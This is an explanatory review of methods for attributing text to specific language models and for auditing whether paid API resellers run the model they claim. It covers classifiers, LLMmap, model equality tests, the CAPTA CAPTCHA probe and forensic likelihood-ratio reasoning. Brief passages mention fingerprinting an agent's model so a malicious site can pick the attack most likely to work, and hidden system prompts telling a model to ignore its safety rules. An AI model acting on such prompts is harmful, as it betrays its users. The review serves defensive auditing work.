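*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measures several causes of differences between models on one scale, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode one model's text using another model's probabilities. It is zero for identical models and has no upper limit. The paper estimates it from the probabilities that models assigned to 10,000 existing passages.

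| Models compared | Divergence, in bits per byte of text |
|---|---|
| Same model, different seed | About 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Same series, different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Two models of the same type, such as Llama 2 | 0.95 |
| Two models of any type | 2.2 |

The figures for fine-tuning, quantization and pairs of models are medians. The quantization figure is surprisingly high, since FLIPS had trouble detecting 8-bit quantization. Quantization may change a model's predictions of existing web text without much effect on its random choices.

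In both sets of experiments, chance produced much smaller differences than those between unrelated models. Training data is probably the largest cause, because accuracy fell sharply when Suzuki and colleagues trained every model on the same text, and because Mansour and Heckel's classifier worked from the datasets alone. Size probably comes next, though its effect varies widely. Settings and seeds are harder to rank, since the effect of a setting depends on how much it is changed.

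### What post-training adds and what it keeps

Post-training adds many biases. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave 4,442 requests, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", to Olmo 3 7B after each stage of its training. They called a request biased if the model gave the same answer in more than 65% of 30 attempts. The share of biased requests rose from 17.8% for the base model to 35.8% after fine-tuning on example conversations, 46.2% after training on preferred answers, and 51.5% after reinforcement learning.

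Most of the biases that appeared during post-training depended on the wording of the request. The researchers put each choice into everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Over post-training, the share of requests with a bias that persisted in these situations rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, while the share with a bias that didn't persist rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Biases that depend on wording should be more useful to an investigator who can ask a model fixed questions than to one who has only an existing text.

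The base model always answered 1 when asked for a random number. After fine-tuning, it answered 42 in 73% of cases, and the fine-tuning data included a request for a random number with the answer 42. That match doesn't prove the cause, and Vo and colleagues could trace only a small fraction of biases to a single example. They found stronger evidence by fine-tuning the model again on 60 other requests of this kind, each with many different answers. The share of the original 4,442 requests that drew biased answers fell from 35.8% to 21.0%, which shows that fine-tuning data can change such biases. This may also help explain why Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell post-trained models apart more easily than base models.

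Some biases from pretraining survive post-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and measured 32 biases in judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The models they produced resembled others with the same base model more than others with the same fine-tuning data. However, the researchers measured biases in judgement rather than habits of wording, and they used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the original weights. Heavier post-training may overwrite more, which is how Bruckner explained why Nvidia's derivative of Llama 3.3 answered more like Qwen models.

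Suzuki and colleagues compared marks left before fine-tuning with marks left during it, using their own small models. When they fine-tuned one base model on the same examples in three different orders, the network identified the right version 40.3% of the time. When they gave three base models from different seeds identical fine-tuning, it was right 40.8% of the time. Both kinds of mark were therefore detectable, but only slightly more often than the one time in three expected from guessing.

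### Relatives too close to tell apart

Two developers working separately are very unlikely to produce identical models, because they would have to use the same data, model size, settings, initial weights and order of training texts. The differences between their models may still be too small to identify either one from a short text.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how identification accuracy falls as models become more alike. Given one answer, their classifier picked the right model 81.4% of the time from eight candidates, each from a different family. When choosing between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, it was right only 61.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If its errors on separate answers were independent, a majority vote would need about 50 answers to be right 95% of the time.

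They also used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and applied the change at seven strengths. The stronger the change, the easier it was to distinguish the result from the original, but versions at neighbouring strengths were almost impossible to tell apart.

Short texts are harder to attribute. Modarres and colleagues paraphrased the answers from the eight families and removed their formatting and punctuation. They could then identify the right model about half the time from full answers, but only 22% to 27% of the time from 50-word passages, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A paragraph may therefore be enough to suggest that a Llama model wrote it, but not which Llama model.

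## What other questions identify a model, and what have checks of paid services found?

Requests for things other than random numbers and coin flips can also identify a model. Most research on these other requests aims to check that a company selling access to a model is really running that model. Customers usually reach the model through an API, which lets their programs send prompts and receive replies, so they can't see whether the company has substituted a cheaper model.

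### A few chosen questions

LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese introduced in 2024, is the usual starting point for identifying a model by asking it questions. They searched for questions whose answers differ greatly between models but change little when the same model runs under different conditions, and settled on eight. A neural network turns the answers into an embedding, and the tester picks the known model whose embedding is nearest. Like other closed-set methods, LLMmap always names one of the known models, even when the right one is not among them.

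TRAP tests whether a service is running a particular model. The tester asks for a random number and adds a string of characters optimized by computer to make the target model answer with a number chosen in advance. Other models give scattered answers to the same prompt.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test to check whether a service's replies come from the same probability distribution as the genuine model's. The tester sends the same prompts to both at the same settings, collects several replies to each prompt, and measures how similar the replies are. A simple measure is the share of positions at which two replies have the same character.

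Let *A* and *A′* be two genuine replies to a prompt, and *B* and *B′* two replies from the service. With *s* for average similarity, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD = *s*(*A*, *A′*) + *s*(*B*, *B′*) − 2*s*(*A*, *B*)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If instead two genuine replies match at 40% of positions on average, two replies from the service at 50%, and a genuine reply and a service reply at 30%, the MMD is 0.4 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. To see whether chance could produce such a value, the tester shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the MMD each time.

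Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had altered themselves, by quantizing them or adding a watermark. They had the models continue each of 25 short Wikipedia passages about ten times. With false alarms limited to 5%, the test's median detection rate for these alterations was 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting that a model's weights were stored in 16 bits instead of 32. Complete swaps were easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap except some between Llama models, such as the swap between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which it detected 75% of the time.

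In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies sold four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run genuine copies for comparison. They accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version, and 11 of the 31 endpoints still failed. Perplexity failed every test, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and that no provider learned of the research before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

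Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the genuine model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That doesn't prove Perplexity was running another model. The paper prints three of Perplexity's continuations of a passage about a book, and all three give the same publisher and year, while the genuine model's vary. A lower temperature than the researchers requested could also cause this repetition.

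### Swaps that are hard to detect

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well such tests work against a provider trying to avoid detection. They concluded that tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. Comparing token probabilities instead doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary noise in running a model also changes the probabilities.

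A provider can also swap the model for only some requests. If it diverts a random share *q* of them, the MMD falls to *q*² times its value for a complete swap, because the MMD is a squared distance. Diverting 20% of requests therefore leaves only 4% of the signal. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the diverted share as well as detect the swap.

A provider that recognises unusual test questions can also evade a check by sending them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by using 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They send each prompt once to the service and 100 times to a genuine copy of the model on their own computer.

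One test scores a service's reply by finding each token's position in the genuine model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least likely, and averaging the logarithms of these positions. It then calculates what percentage of 100 genuine replies to the same prompt have a lower score. If the service is running the genuine model, its reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among the genuine ones, so the percentages for 100 prompts should be spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If they bunch together, the service is probably running a different model.

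Zhu and colleagues varied the share of swapped requests from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range. Their rank test averaged 39% for a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B, compared with 21% for an MMD test that also used 100 queries. It averaged 86% to 90% for hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. The rank test flagged them about 5% of the time, the rate expected from false alarms alone.

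The rank test requires the tester to run a genuine copy of the model, so it can't be used for models such as Claude and GPT-5, whose weights are secret. A customer can only check a service that claims to offer those models by comparing it with the developer's own API.

### Questions that fit the service

Many services add a long system prompt that limits the model to one subject, so a shopping assistant may refuse to answer a test question about computer code. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, tested LLMmap's eight questions against common safety filters. One filter classed three of the questions as attempts to override the model's instructions, and another classed four as attempts to break its safety rules. A filter for irrelevant questions, set up for 18 different assistants, rejected the questions in 133 of 144 trials.

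AdaptPrint instead has a language model write questions about the service's own subject. It then compares the service with the candidate models in three ways:

- Each candidate answers the same question.
- Each candidate receives the beginning of the service's answer and continues it, starting from three different points. The method compares these continuations with what the service actually wrote.
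- The service and the candidates all answer a follow-up question, with the earlier question and answer included in the prompt.

The last two comparisons are meant to reduce the influence of the hidden system prompt. A long passage of the model's own writing gives the model more context to follow, and the right candidate should continue that passage much as the original did. The method scores each pair of answers on shared word sequences and similarity of meaning.

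Li and colleagues tested 12 models, each with 18 system prompts. AdaptPrint sent the service six queries, three starting questions and three follow-ups, and picked the right model from 27 candidates 80.6% of the time. With only one starting question, accuracy was 56% to 66%. LLMmap's accuracy was 36.6% when its reference answers came from models with a general system prompt. When the references covered many system prompts and there were only 12 candidates, LLMmap reached 57.4%, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint. AdaptPrint sends most of its queries to the candidates, 15 to each, and a full check costs about four cents.

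### Multiple-choice questions

A developer looking for unlicensed copies of its model wants a fingerprint that survives quantization and fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues list among the ordinary changes such methods must withstand. Someone checking a service wants a test that detects those changes, as Zhu and colleagues point out, so no single method can serve both purposes well.

Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) address the developer's problem in *Beyond QA Matching*. They ask each model 971 multiple-choice questions, once in the original form and 13 more times with small edits, such as a change of format. Each time, they record the probabilities of the answers A, B, C and D. If an edit raises the probability of A from 40% to 60%, the response for A is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A negative response means the probability fell.

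For each pair of models, the method selects the 25 questions on which both react most strongly, then measures whether they react in the same direction. Two models can prefer different answers and still react to the edits in the same way. The method found the documented parent of all 22 derived models in the test from among 19 candidates. Model equality testing found 14 and LLMmap found 5, although neither was designed to trace ancestry.

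The method requires 13,594 inputs per model and the probabilities of all four answers, which most paid services don't provide. It is therefore more useful for comparing models that an investigator can run than for checking a reseller.

*CAPTA* identifies the model behind an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, from the model's chosen answers alone. A website can't question that model directly, so CAPTA presents its questions as a CAPTCHA, a test normally used to check that visitors are human. The paper treats this as a security risk because a malicious site that knows the model can choose the attack most likely to work on it.

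CAPTA's questions ask for preferences, and the list of options matters as much as the question. Asked to choose a classic shape for board-game tokens, four models each picked "meeple", a small wooden figure, 20 times out of 20. With that option removed, Claude Sonnet 5 always chose a thimble and Kimi K2.6 a car, while GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always chose a knight and Gemini 3.7 Flash a cone. CAPTA uses a language model to search for options whose removal makes the models' choices easier to tell apart.

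The researchers recorded about 50 answers per question from each of 25 models. With one new answer to each of ten questions, they identified the right model 99.0% of the time on average. Grok 4.6, the hardest model to identify, required 21 questions to reach 99%. In a separate test with 30 questions and five models missing from the list, CAPTA classified 89.9% of the missing models as unknown and correctly identified 94.7% of the listed ones. FLIPS did much worse, but its test was harder.

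Accuracy fell somewhat when real agents answered the questions. Across 28 combinations of four agents and seven models, it averaged 94.1% from ten answers and 99.7% from 30. The lowest accuracy from ten answers was 67.1%, for Claude Sonnet 5 in an agent called OpenClaw, but this rose to 96.5% with 30. OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the model's choices.

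### Unofficial resellers

Some companies resell access to models such as GPT-5 without the developer's permission, often to customers in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. If a service substitutes a different model, papers that used the service may report results for the wrong model.

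Between September and December 2025, the researchers checked eight models at each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints. LLMmap matched 11 of them (45.8%) to a different model from the one on sale:

| Model sold | Closest match at service A | Closest match at service E | Closest match at service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | As sold | Qwen2.5 7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | GLM-4 9B | As sold |
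| GPT-5 mini | As sold | As sold | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As sold | As sold | As sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As sold | As sold | As sold |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek V3, a dated release | As sold | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat | As sold | DeepSeek Chat |

To estimate how often the methods make mistakes, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest endpoints and three with swapped models. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the checks on honest endpoints and missed 5% of the swaps. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

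Those error rates suggest that many of the 11 mismatches are real, but they don't show that LLMmap identified the right replacement. Only four of the matches were to another developer's model. In four others, the match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and that substitution would be unlikely to save the seller money. LLMmap may have confused closely related models in some of these cases.

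The GPT-5 results are also doubtful. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the two endpoints matched to GLM-4 9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a replacement can perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tests, but such a small model seems unlikely to come so close on difficult mathematics. The endpoints' answers to LLMmap's questions were also far from its GLM-4 reference, at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, whereas the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own reference. The endpoints were more likely running something else, with GLM-4 only the closest match among LLMmap's reference models.

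The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek Reasoner at service A because two results support the same conclusion. LLMmap matched the service's model to DeepSeek Chat, which doesn't reason before answering, and that model scored 38.9 points lower on the mathematics problems than the official service's did.

A service can also pass the identity check and still perform badly. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy there on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. To judge quality, customers therefore need to test a service on their own tasks as well as check which model it runs.

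### Harmless reasons for a mismatch

An honest provider can fail these tests too. Bruckner found clear differences between companies running the same model, and several ordinary causes could explain them.

Quantization, which lowers a model's numerical precision, changes its probabilities but may have little effect on the customer's work. Whether it is acceptable depends partly on whether the provider discloses it. Of the nine companies in Gao and colleagues' audit, only Together disclosed that it quantized models.

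A developer may update a model without changing the name customers use to request it. Reference answers collected a month earlier then come from an older version, and a reseller that passes every request to the developer will appear to have changed models. A tester can reduce this problem by collecting the reference answers and the reseller's answers on the same day.

The software that serves a model may handle the temperature setting differently, format the prompt in another way or, as Fireworks disclosed doing, reuse stored replies to similar prompts. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the MMD test raised an alarm every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, and when the researchers put it back, the alarm rate fell to 21%. The rank test never found a significant difference.

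Different hardware had little effect in the same study. All the tests accepted genuine models run on another type of Nvidia chip.

A detectable difference also doesn't have to mean worse answers. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap.

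## How many answers are enough, and how often is a match wrong?

The strength of a match depends on how many answers the tester has and how differently the candidate models behave. Even a fairly good test can flag more honest providers than dishonest ones if substitution is rare.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the same evidence. Let *E* be a set of answers from a source that is either model *A* or model *B*. The ratio is

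LR = P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)

where P(*E* | *A*) is the probability of getting those answers from *A*. A ratio of 10 means that *A* is ten times as likely as *B* to give them. An answer that nearly every model gives, such as "oak" for a tree, has a ratio close to 1.

The ratio isn't the probability that *A* is the source. That also depends on what the tester knew beforehand:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

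This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that in a trial, the expert supplies the likelihood ratio, and the prior odds are for the judge or jury to set.

If the answers are independent, their ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and odds of 1,000 to 1 are 6.9 nats. When *A* really is the source, each answer adds on average

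*D*(*A* ‖ *B*) = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* ln(*a<sub>i</sub>*/*b<sub>i</sub>*)

where *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the two models' probabilities for answer *i*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Kishino and colleagues used to compare trained models. Here it gives the speed at which evidence builds up.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose two models answer a request for a random number as follows. The probabilities are invented.

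| Answer | Model A | Model B | Evidence for A, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50% | 10% | +1.61 |
| 47 | 10% | 50% | −1.61 |
| 73 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Any other number | 30% | 30% | 0 |

If A is the source, each answer adds 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.64 nats on average. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 therefore takes about 11 answers, if the tester had no reason to favour either model beforehand.

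That is only an average, so 11 answers from A would fall short of 1,000 to 1 about half the time. Reaching that ratio 95% of the time takes roughly 25 answers. A serious error is less likely. If B is the source, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1,000 in favour of A is at most one in 1,000, even if the tester keeps asking until the evidence looks good.

The number of answers needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. Suppose A has 50 rivals, each as different from A as B is, and all the candidates are equally likely at the start. The odds on A are then 1 to 50, so the ratio against each rival has to reach 50,000, or 10.8 nats, which takes about 17 answers. With 5,000 rivals, it would take about 24.

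The number of answers needed depends far more on how similar the candidate models are than on how many there are. If a close relative of A answers 42 in 45% of cases and 47 in 15%, and otherwise behaves like A, each answer adds only 0.012 nats of evidence on average. Telling the two apart at odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about 570 answers.

Adding up log-likelihoods also works better than measuring distances when there are few answers. Parikh compared three ways of scoring the same 40 one-word answers, one to each question. Adding log-likelihoods identified the right model out of 94 in 92% of cases. Counting how many answers matched a model's most common one reached 76%, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence reached 65%. The divergence compares distributions, and a single answer gives a very poor estimate of one.

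### Answers missing from the reference sample

A tester estimates each model's probabilities from reference answers, and a small sample will miss some answers the model can give. If 88 never came up in 50 reference answers, its estimated probability is zero. A single 88 from the service would then rule out the right model, however well the other answers fitted.

Smoothing prevents this by adding a small amount to every count. *CAPTA* adds 1, so with 50 reference answers and ten options, an option the model never chose gets a probability of 1/60. Parikh's formula is

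(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)

where *n* is the number of times the model gave the answer, *N* is the number of reference answers and *V* is the number of different answers to that question across all models, plus one. With *N* = 8 and *V* = 20, an unseen answer gets 1%, and an answer the model gave every time gets 81%. The amount matters when the sample is this small. Adding 0.01 instead of 0.1 made no difference to Parikh's accuracy, but adding 1 lowered it by about five percentage points.

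Forensic statisticians have a similar difficulty when a matching trait appears nowhere in their reference data, and they have to decide how strong the match is as evidence. They call this the rare type match problem, and it is the subject of *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026).

### Answers that depend on each other

Thirty answers from one conversation are not independent, because after answering 42 the model may be less likely to give 42 again. The 294 numbers in a NumPrint list are not independent either, so multiplying 294 separate ratios would give a wrong result. Meng and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each list as one example and measuring the share of lists the classifier gets right.

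Starting a new conversation for each question removes this dependence, but conditions the conversations share can still shift all the answers in the same direction. When *CAPTA* asked MiniMax-M3 to pick a museum exhibit, its most common choice in a neutral setting was a dinosaur (24 of 51 answers). During a task about flights, nine of its ten answers were related to space. Repeating the question a hundred more times during that task presumably wouldn't correct the error, because the answers would lean the same way. Asking different questions helps. With ten different questions, *CAPTA*'s accuracy among seven models was 99.8% in the neutral setting and 98.9% during the flight task.

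In ordinary prose, every token depends on the ones before it. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, illustrate this with an invented model that gives "rises" a probability of 88% after "The sun also", because of Hemingway's novel, but only 0.1% after "The sun is". The tester can still add the logarithms by using each token's probability given the text so far. Radvand and colleagues prove that for models that differ enough, the risks of naming the wrong source and of missing the right one both fall exponentially as the text gets longer.

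Their test needs those probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. A tester can estimate them by asking the model to continue the text many times from each position. About 1,000 samples per position were enough in most of their experiments, so a 200-token passage would need about 200,000. The probabilities also depend on the prompt, which the tester usually doesn't know.

### When the calculated odds are far too high

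In Parikh's audit, answers from an endpoint labelled DeepSeek V4 Flash matched Qwen 3.8 27B better than DeepSeek by 0.25 nats per question. Over 96 questions, that adds up to 24 nats, or odds of billions to 1 in favour of Qwen. Four days later, the same endpoint's closest match was Grok 4.5.

The first figure is not credible because the calculation assumes that one of the two reference profiles describes the endpoint exactly, and probably neither did. Each profile contained only eight answers per question, and billing records showed that the endpoint was adding 79 tokens to every message. Parikh calls the result a near miss and leaves the model's identity unresolved.

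Accuracy figures can also mislead because researchers often take their reference and test data from the same collection, as Bruckner did in the split-half test and Meng and colleagues did with NumPrint. The reference then fits the test data better than it would fit data collected a month later from someone else's service.

In Parikh's tests, which used 20 questions asked twice, accuracy was 90.7% on answers from the original collection. It was 90% on answers collected from 14 of the models on a later day, so the delay made little difference. But accuracy fell to 82% when the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" and to 74% when it gave the model a name and a friendly persona. A customer can't see whether a provider has added such a prompt.

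Time may matter more for other kinds of test. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to use language models to judge partly finished reasoning. They set their pass marks in advance, and neither of their two studies passed the initial check that the judges were reliable. The same request to the same model name could give a different reading the next day. Running the model on their own server, with software designed to keep other users' requests from affecting the result, helped only when the server was lightly loaded, and disagreement rose 8.4-fold under heavy load.

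### How often a flagged service is really at fault

Suppose a customer checks 1,000 endpoints and 5% of them have a substituted model. At Bruckner's equal error rate, the test wrongly flags 7.3% of unsubstituted endpoints and misses 7.3% of substitutions.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Honest | 69 | 881 | 950 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Only 40% of the flagged endpoints actually have a substituted model, although the test is right 92.7% of the time. Endpoints without a substituted model outnumber those with one by 19 to 1, so even a low error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. A pass is much more reliable, since only 4 of the 885 endpoints that passed have a substituted model.

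The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A flag is 0.927/0.073 = 12.7 times as likely for a substituted model as for an honest endpoint. Multiplying by prior odds of 1 to 19 gives 0.67, or about two real substitutions for every three false alarms.

The share of endpoints with a substituted model, or base rate, therefore matters as much as the test. Parikh confirmed one substitution among 96 endpoints on OpenRouter and couldn't resolve two other cases. If the true rate there is 1%, 11% of the flags from the test above would be correct. Among the unofficial resellers that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied, 11 of 24 endpoints appeared to be running a different model. Some of those mismatches were doubtful, but if only a quarter of such endpoints had a substituted model, 81% of flags would still be correct.

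A stricter threshold would help. For nine out of ten flags to be correct at a base rate of 5%, a test that catches 80% of substitutions must wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of honest endpoints. Bruckner's data set is too small to test whether any threshold achieves this, because 0.5% of its 165 genuine claims is less than one claim. With so few claims, the true rate behind the 7.3% figure could also plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

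Repeating the same test helps less than it seems to, because a provider wrongly flagged for a harmless setting will probably fail again for the same reason. A second flag would raise the 40% to 89% only if the errors were independent. Parikh retested the four mismatched endpoints on a later day and with a different system prompt, and all four failed both times, including one that was probably running the right model with its reasoning turned off. Evidence of a different kind, such as the billing records in the Llama 4 Maverick case, is more useful.

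### Many candidates and missing ones

A test designed to check one claim is unreliable for searching a long list of candidates. If each wrong candidate has a 7.3% chance of passing, comparing an unknown model with 94 candidates will produce about seven false matches.

When there are many candidates, the best match may be a wrong model that scored highest by chance. In a blinded test of ten models, Parikh's method made two mistakes when it used 20 questions. In one of them, the true model scored 5.9 nats below the winner, which means odds of 365 to 1 in favor of the wrong model. If the estimated probabilities were exact, a particular wrong model would get that far ahead by chance in at most one of 365 tests. With 93 wrong candidates, the chance that at least one of them does so could be as high as 25%.

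The same problem arises when an auditor checks many services. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model and corrected for the number of comparisons, so that no more than about 5% of the flags should be due to chance. This flagged 22 of the 96 endpoints, but 18 still matched their claimed model. Such corrections reduce false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by harmless differences in settings.

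If the true source isn't on the list, extra answers can make a wrong match look stronger. Suppose the candidates are still models A and B, but the answers come from model C, which says 42 in 30% of cases, 47 in 10% and 73 in 30%. Each answer adds 0.32 nats on average in favour of A over B, so after about 22 answers the odds for A reach 1,000 to 1, although neither model is the source. The answer 73 comes up three times as often as it would from A or B, but this doesn't affect the likelihood ratio because A and B give 73 the same probability. The tester therefore also has to check whether the best candidate fits the answers well.

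Closed-set accuracy leaves out models that aren't on the list. If a fifth of the services tested were running a model outside Parikh's list, the method's 92.5% accuracy would fall to 74% at best. Methods that can return "none of these" reduce the problem, but FLIPS recognised only 41% of samples from sources not on its list. Unlisted models are also harder to detect when the list is longer, because they are more likely to resemble a model on it. *CAPTA* detected 97.9% of unlisted models when it had 5 known models for comparison, and 89.9% when it had 20.

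### How forensic scientists state such evidence

Forensic scientists have long had to report matches that might be coincidences. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which is guidance for England and Wales, prefers a numerical likelihood ratio where there are enough data. Where data are limited, experts should give only its order of magnitude, along with a standard phrase:

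| Likelihood ratio | How much more probable the observations are under one explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | No more probable |
| 3 to 10 | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Very much more probable |

By this scale, the flag with a ratio of 12.7 is "more probable" if the provider substituted the model than if it didn't, yet 60% of such flags were false alarms. Concluding from the ratio alone that the provider probably substituted the model is the prosecutor's fallacy. The Regulator suggests standard wording for reports to warn readers that strong support for an explanation doesn't make it the more likely one.

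Experts must also compare two explanations that can't both be true, and the result can depend on which alternative they choose. One endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 gave answers that matched the older Kimi K2. This is strong evidence for K2 if the alternative is that the provider was running K2.5 normally. But K2.5 with its reasoning turned off gives the same answers as K2, so against that alternative the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the test can't tell which model was running.

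The Regulator also warns against counting the same evidence twice by treating related observations as independent. Without a large and relevant set of data, it considers a ratio above 1,000 unlikely for a single observation. An expert who reported odds of billions to 1 from a few hundred one-word answers would need a strong justification.

These rules are becoming international. The ISO standard *Forensic sciences* (2025) sets requirements for interpreting evidence in every forensic discipline, whether the interpretation relies on human judgement or a statistical model. In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) call for methods calibrated and validated under the conditions of real cases.

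A method is well calibrated if its stated ratios are accurate, so that results with a ratio of 100 occur 100 times as often when the first explanation is true as when the second is. Most classifier scores aren't well calibrated. To calibrate a distance such as Bruckner's, a tester could measure how often each value occurs when the models are the same and when they differ, then divide one frequency by the other. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) uses this approach to identify synthetic speech.

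Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, applied calibrated likelihood ratios to text from GPT-4o. They gave the model samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and told it to rewrite another text in that person's style. Six verification methods then compared the result with the person's real writing. A positive log ratio meant that the method wrongly favored the person as the author, and a value near zero was inconclusive. The imitations generally failed, and some methods rejected them more accurately than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Part of the reason was GPT-4o's more varied vocabulary.

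That study is about whether a particular person wrote a text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) says that forensic linguists increasingly have to determine which model wrote a text, too. Parikh and *CAPTA* already calculate the likelihoods needed for this, but they use them to rank candidates and don't test whether the resulting odds are accurate.

Courts may not accept a score on its own. Radvand and colleagues describe a New York case in which a university found a student guilty of misconduct after Turnitin's AI detector gave a score of 100%. The court annulled the finding because the university had ignored evidence in the student's favour and hadn't given the student a proper hearing.

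## When does attribution fail?

Attribution can fail when a model's writing changes and no longer matches the tester's reference texts, though the tester may be able to collect new ones. New references won't help if the differences between the models are gone. Rewriting a text often leaves those differences in place but hides them from a classifier that wasn't trained on rewritten text, so they only seem to be gone.

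### Rewritten text

Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, used 16,384 texts about companies' financial risks from each of seven models. One classifier counted words and two-word phrases, and the other was a neural network. Both learned only from the original texts. Language models then rewrote the texts in several ways, and the classifiers had to name the model that wrote each original.

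| Text | Word counts | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten in the style of human financial reports | 29.0% | 9.4% |

Random guessing among seven models would be right 14.3% of the time. On the style-rewritten texts, the neural network did worse than it would have by always naming the same model, so the new style must have pushed it towards particular wrong answers. Rewriting meant to disguise the source lowers accuracy more than ordinary paraphrasing does.

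Armstrong also trained a classifier to separate the machine texts from paragraphs in company reports filed in 2019 or earlier. Its area under the curve stayed above 0.9999 after every kind of rewriting, so the rewritten texts were still easy to distinguish from the human ones. The result may not apply to other human writing, because the classifier could have learned to separate summaries, which the machine texts were, from extracts, which the human texts were. Still, an investigator may be able to show that a machine wrote a text without being able to identify which model it was.

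### Had the classifier seen rewritten text before?

The classifiers in the table, whose accuracy dropped to 53.1%, were trained only on original responses. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on rewritten responses, so the drop doesn't contradict their finding that classifiers still identified the right model for more than 90% of paraphrased and translated responses.

Armstrong's own experiments support this explanation. A third classifier, which counted short runs of characters, identified 51.0% of the paraphrases and 49.0% of the style-rewritten texts when it was trained only on originals. When its training data included examples of every kind of rewriting, it identified at least 99.3% of the texts of each kind.

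A paraphrase replaces many of the words that identify a model but keeps most of the content, including which points the model chose and how much detail it gave. A classifier trained on the original texts probably gives the content little weight because the words are easier to use. Training it on paraphrases makes it rely on the features that remain.

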